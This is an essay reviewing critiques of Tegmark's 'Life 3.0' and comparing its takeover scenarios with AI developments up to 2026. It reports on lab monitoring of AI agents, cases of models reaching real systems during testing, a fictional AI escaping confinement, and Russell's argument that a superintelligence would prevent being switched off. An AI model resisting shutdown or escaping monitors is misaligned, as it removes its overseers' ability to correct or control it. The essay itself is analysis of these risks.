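
Leonardo Impett, in an essay for New Left Review, questioned whether an AI like Prometheus could learn enough to take over. Tegmark's argument that machines can think begins with the NAND gate, a simple electronic part that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 0 only when both are 1. An engineer can connect enough of these gates to carry out any rule that a table of inputs and outputs can describe. Alan Turing showed that a computer capable of a certain minimum set of operations can simulate any other, given unlimited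 time and memory. Tegmark infers that the same computation can run on any suitable material, and that intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection".

Impett accepts the mathematics but not the last step of the argument. Turing's result concerns which computations a machine can run. It doesn't explain how the machine would find the right computation, or what experience it would need to learn about the world. He writes that many AI researchers who accept Turing's proof would doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter instead of by touching and interfering with things.

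These are among the sources that Prometheus learns from. Tegmark defines universal intelligence as the ability to acquire general intelligence "given access to data and resources", which leaves open whether text and video are enough. They might be enough for making films and running news channels. Impett's objection applies more strongly to the part of the story in which Prometheus discovers new physical effects. Human engineers test its reports, but Prometheus has already worked out the next steps without the years of trial and error that such research normally takes.

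Impett also complained that Tegmark disregarded the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence and treated the laws of physics as the only limits. Tegmark estimates that the physical limit on computing is 33 orders of magnitude beyond the machines of 2017, which would take over two centuries to reach even if computers doubled in power every couple of years. This shows that computers could become far more powerful, but not how to write a program that thinks. Tegmark's discussion of running costs and hardware delays is more practical than Impett allows, though it assumes that somebody will eventually succeed.

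Impett finds even less in the book about the role of machine learning systems in global capitalism. Tegmark does discuss what AI might do to the economy, blaming digital technology for inequality and observing that corporations already own most of the economy. He says less about how the economy shapes AI, including who pays for it and what they want in return. In the Omega story, a company's commercial products fund the research, but the team is chosen for its idealism and seems untroubled by investors. Impett notes that wealthy industrialists had joined the AI safety movement, and he thinks it would be a mistake to believe the movement grew up among worried engineers. The industrialists' involvement is a good reason to examine the movement's priorities, but it has no bearing on whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

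### What deserves attention first

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), Hanson argued for waiting. He reasoned that people will know more about the problem later and that money spent on it now can't be spent on something else, so he wanted a compelling reason to act early. He expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late. That expectation follows from his doubts about foom, because a gradual takeoff would give people weaker systems to learn from.

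Hanson had written that foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI risk now. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, an online reply, argued that there were other reasons, which someone who rejected foom could accept. That weakens the case for waiting without making Tegmark's opening story more likely. Few people seem to have taken up the rest of Hanson's argument. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) wrote that others in the debate seemed not to have engaged with him for years.

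Some people thought superintelligence was too distant to worry about. Russell, like Tegmark, replied that making it safe might take a long time. He argued that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. But the asteroid in his example is already on its way, and the doubters dispute whether superintelligence is.

Russell's reply to Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars deals with this better. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI. He compares this to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. He was also surprised that a major report from the AI100 organisation called superhuman robots probably impossible without offering evidence.

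Many AI researchers told Russell that people could simply switch a dangerous machine off. He replied that a superintelligent machine would have foreseen this and prevented it, not from fear of death but because it couldn't achieve its goal once it was off. The reply works for a machine already far cleverer than its operators, but it is a weaker answer to Hanson, who expects people to meet less capable machines first and learn how to control them.

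Physics Today published Brian Keating's favourable review of *Life 3.0* in 2018. Kanta Dihal (2020) was less sympathetic to the subject in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, her review for the same magazine of *Human Compatible*, Russell's book on controlling AI. She praised Russell's writing but thought too many people were writing about superintelligence instead of more pressing problems such as algorithmic injustice. She considered global warming and world war much greater risks than the arrival of superintelligence within a generation.

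Dihal described Tegmark's book as mostly about ways in which a superintelligence might be horrible to people. That is unfair to a book whose scenarios include two utopias and a protector god, but her argument about priorities doesn't depend on that description. Russell had ended one chapter with a blogger's suggestion that "a couple of bright people" should start work on the problem, and Dihal agreed, stressing "a few". Her review gives no figures for how many people were already working on it or what else they could have done, both of which are needed to judge whether the field had too many.

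Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) made a similar complaint more angrily. It named Tegmark alongside Bostrom and Elon Musk and contrasted their fears with harm AI was already doing. Google's search results had presented black women as angry or as sexual objects, and companies were selling people's internet activity as data for personalised advertising. Tegmark had called the future of AI "the most important conversation of our time", which is a claim about priorities, so critics were entitled to ask what it left out, even though present harms don't make a future catastrophe less likely.

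Russell's example of social media belongs to both debates. Companies set their algorithms to maximise clicks, and he says the algorithms learned to do so by manipulating users' preferences, with disastrous results for democracy. A badly chosen goal did harm without any superintelligence, so research on giving machines better goals might help with present problems as well as future ones. It would help much less with the sale of personal data, where the software does what its owners want.

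## The scenarios and the doubts against events, 2022 to 2026

Most of the arguments up to 2020 concerned machines that nobody had built. Late in 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that could converse on almost any subject, and people could begin to compare the claims of the book and its critics with real systems. By 2026 AI companies were using AI to help build better AI, as the Omega Team does in Tegmark's opening story. Unlike the Omega Team, which works quickly and in secret, these companies were publicly known and had taken years to get that far.

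### Speed and secrecy

From 2022 to 2026, AI improved roughly as Hanson expected, gradually and with the leading teams only a little ahead of their rivals. Companies spent years getting from ChatGPT to programs that can carry out research tasks, using vast amounts of computing power and data. Johnson, who reviewed the book in May 2026, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the companies trying to outdo one another, and adds that China threatens America's lead.

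The Omegas hide behind shell companies, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discussed its progress in the documents for its stock-market listing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause.

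Companies do keep their methods secret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company as far ahead as the Omegas would have little reason to worry about helping its rivals. The redactions therefore suggest that Anthropic's rivals were close behind, as Hanson expected, although a small lead could grow if AI sped up the leader's research much more than everyone else's.

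### AI that works on AI

In Tegmark's account, an intelligence explosion becomes possible once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Anthropic has tried to measure how close it is to that point. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and how a company divides its computing power.

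A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the first measurement. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models graded the work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached AL5.

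The increase is striking even though Claude models did the grading. But 26% is still well under half of the work, and the share of work Claude does doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people have to check what it does.

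*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks estimating how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR concluded that the pace of improvement on well-defined tasks had about doubled. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. It also rests largely on tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

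Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether each improvement gets harder as the AI gets better, a question Tegmark took from Bostrom and left open. One doubling of the pace isn't enough to answer it. At double the pace, a year's progress also still takes six months, whereas Prometheus produces its second version in an hour.

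Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article in Decrypt. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

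The two statements are hard to reconcile, partly because the phrase has two meanings. The News International uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that could develop its own successor with no human help, and says "we are not there yet". AI of the first kind plainly exists, but only the second kind resembles Prometheus, and even Prometheus had human help, since the Omegas built its hardware.

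Other results show that AI still did some tasks badly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. The agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a finished model. OpenAI said that humans were still central to AI development.

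*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research institute Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. In the published technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Irving Good's argument requires a machine that beats people at all intellectual work, including the inventive part. These early results, based on a single technique, are some evidence that AI was helping with the routine part first.

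Hanson's argument about suddenness has held up better so far. But he also advised waiting for concrete signs of trouble before spending much on the problem. A company has now told investors that its AI may soon double the pace of AI research, which is close to such a sign.

### Keeping the machine in

Tegmark imagined builders who kept a self-improving AI off the internet for fear that it would escape. Real companies make money by connecting their models to other people's computers, and also let AI agents work on the companies' own systems.

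Anthropic relies on monitoring instead. One program checks what an agent is about to do and can block or change a dangerous action. IT之家 reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that this program had intervened in about one in 47,000, or about 20,000 that month. A second program examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People review only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

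Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had reached real systems in several cases during testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he "felt very viscerally" about one breach. These cases suggest that Tegmark overestimated how carefully people would confine a powerful machine, though they fall short of Prometheus's escape and takeover. They also lend some weight to Impett's complaint that the book neglected capitalism's role in AI.

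### Text and bodies

Impett doubted that a machine could learn about the world from text without touching anything. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

This is a problem for the strong form of Impett's doubt, because a model that learned largely from text had picked up enough about space, objects and movement to steer a body it had not been trained with. But a simulation is itself a program, with simpler physics than a real kitchen or factory, and the model failed in 39 attempts. Developers also no longer train models on text alone. Models now practise by trial and error on tasks that software can mark, which lets them interfere with things, though only with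 computer programs.

The result provides little evidence about whether an AI could discover new physical effects, as Prometheus does in the part of the Omega story where Impett's objection was strongest. Steering a simulated robot requires knowledge that people have already written down many times, but no text describes an undiscovered effect, so somebody still has to run the experiment to find it.

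### How near it looks now

Forecasts changed a lot in the nine years after *Life 3.0* was published. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Its forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil was much more cautious, giving a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month.

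The dates 2027 and 2040 differ partly because they refer to different events. AI could replace AI researchers years before it could do every other job, so comparing the odds is fairer. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the forecasters gave 35% to 65% for a similar result a year earlier. The forecasters relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, so anyone who trusts METR's lower figures more than its higher ones has reason to lean towards Erdil.

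In 2026 Erdil, a cautious forecaster, still expected these machines sooner than most researchers Tegmark had polled at FLI's AI safety conferences by 2017. Their median dates were 2055 and 2047. Even a 20% chance within about two years is far more than Tegmark needed for his comparison with home insurance.

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran a much larger survey, questioning 2,778 published AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents' combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A smaller survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060.

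These numbers depend heavily on the question. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved to 2116, though the two achievements are nearly the same. Individuals also changed their minds quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" that would need another decade of work. Two months later, he tried some new ones and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

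Grace and colleagues also supply the odds on a fast takeoff that Hanson found missing from the book. They asked researchers how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of first beating them at every task. The median answer was 10%, rising to 60% for within thirty years. Most of these researchers therefore thought a sudden jump unlikely but didn't dismiss it. The jump they were asked about could take up to two years, while Prometheus becomes formidable in a day.

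### From choosing a future to forbidding one

Tegmark's institute, FLI, made stronger demands as the technology advanced. Its open letter of 2015 had asked for research. In March 2023 it published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but they continued.

FLI then issued a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories include two of the book's first reviewers, Stuart Russell and Yuval Noah Harari. Russell denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Harari,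 who had complained in 2017 that philosophers would not settle their questions in time, called superintelligence "completely unnecessary".

The book had invited readers to choose among twelve futures, eight of which contain superintelligence. The call would rule out all eight until its two conditions are met. This is partly consistent with the book, because Tegmark wrote in 2017 that people had to solve goal alignment before anyone developed a superintelligence, and requiring public support still gives people some of the choice he had offered readers. But he had also said then that technology could not be stopped, and he was now campaigning to stop one kind of it. The call doesn't specify who would enforce the ban. The closest of the twelve futures is "1984", in which a surveillance state enforces one.

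FLI supported the call with a poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The poll is better evidence of public opinion than the book's online survey, whose respondents volunteered, but FLI was campaigning on the issue and wrote both the questions and the explanations that came with them.

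Tegmark overstated the poll result. He said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. But the other 95% may include people with no opinion, so they don't necessarily all oppose a race.

The campaign also addressed some of the present harms that, according to critics such as Kanta Dihal, writers on superintelligence had neglected. In March 2026 FLI announced a partnership with the state of Florida to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI, with a focus on dangerous AI companions. Meanwhile Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged AI developers to coordinate to slow down, a version of FLI's main demand. Anthropic notes that its measurements would change if developers did so.

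### Reading the scenarios again

Johnson, a technical writer who read *Life 3.0* with a book club, thought its questions about self-improving machines and their goals were still highly relevant. He recommended the chapter on goals above all the others. The physics passages about black holes as power stations and spheres built around stars reminded him of *Star Trek*, and he admitted that he temporarily lost sight of Tegmark's purpose. He thought the Asilomar principles were naive because competition between companies and countries seemed to him to decide what happened.

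Johnson wrongly says that Tegmark defines superintelligence by its power to rearrange atoms. He is more persuasive on the Omega story, which he compares with the opening of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In both, he writes, AI gains power by a subtle economic route that nobody would expect. That part of the story doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, so Hanson's objections don't refute it.

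In May 2026, Blaze Media's *MIT’s AI future scenarios range from ‘Star Trek’ utopia to human extinction* (2026) said that MIT had "identified 12 possible future outcomes" and described the television host Pat Gray reading them out. It mentions neither Tegmark nor the book, but the list almost certainly comes from him. He is a professor at MIT, and seven of the twelve labels are his, including the gatekeeper, the protector god and the zookeeper.

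Somebody had changed the rest of the list. The new entries include a "boredom scenario", in which people lose their sense of purpose, and an "oops scenario", in which they build something they can't control. In the new version of "1984", AI runs the surveillance state, which in the book exists to prevent superintelligence. Reversion and self-destruction are gone. These changes leave no future in which people decide against building superintelligence, the option FLI was by then campaigning for. The enslaved god scenario, the closest to the Omega story, is also missing. Gray said which futures he liked, as Tegmark had hoped readers would, but he was choosing from a list that lacked these options.

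*Five Worlds of AI*, a 2023 blog post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, begins with a scenario missing from Tegmark's list. In "AI-Fizzle", progress in AI stalls because better performance requires too much data and computing power. In all of Tegmark's futures without superintelligence, something other than technical failure prevents it, such as a ban or a catastrophe.

In their next two worlds, "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia", AI remains a tool and changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The two worlds have similar technical assumptions but differ in who benefits. Superintelligence is benevolent in "Singularia" and lethal in "Paperclipalypse". Their list leaves out some of the variety in Tegmark's scenarios, and the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments about the missing world in which everyone becomes a cyborg.

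Aaronson and Barak give no probabilities, so Frank Rose's complaint about Tegmark applies to them as well, but they do say what each world would mean for the law. If AI fizzles, regulation hardly matters. In Futurama, regulation should spread power among many developers and perhaps require trials like those for medicines. In Paperclipalypse, only a worldwide ban backed by military force might work, which they suggest is a reason to concentrate on the other worlds, however likely Paperclipalypse is. FLI drew the opposite conclusion from much the same danger.

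*The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, went further towards practical use. It sorts five scenarios by whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or many control the result, the two questions on which Hanson and Tegmark disagreed. Each scenario has two endings, a list of assumptions and a calendar.

When a scenario has dates, readers can check it against events and discard it if it fails. In the scenario called "Plateau", AI that has run short of good data still makes mistakes in basic physics, and progress has slowed further by late 2026. METR's findings at Anthropic make that hard to believe. Readers can't test Tegmark's zookeeper scenario this way, because he never says when or by what steps it would come about.

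CFG wants governments to try a policy against several futures before adopting it. A government might, for example, ban companies from publishing powerful models for anyone to download. An early ban would have helped in one ending of "Plateau", where a research collective breaks the safeguards on such a model and hackers use the unrestricted versions to attack businesses and local governments. In "Big AI", restrictions on open models help a few firms take control of the market, and in one ending even governments can't challenge them.
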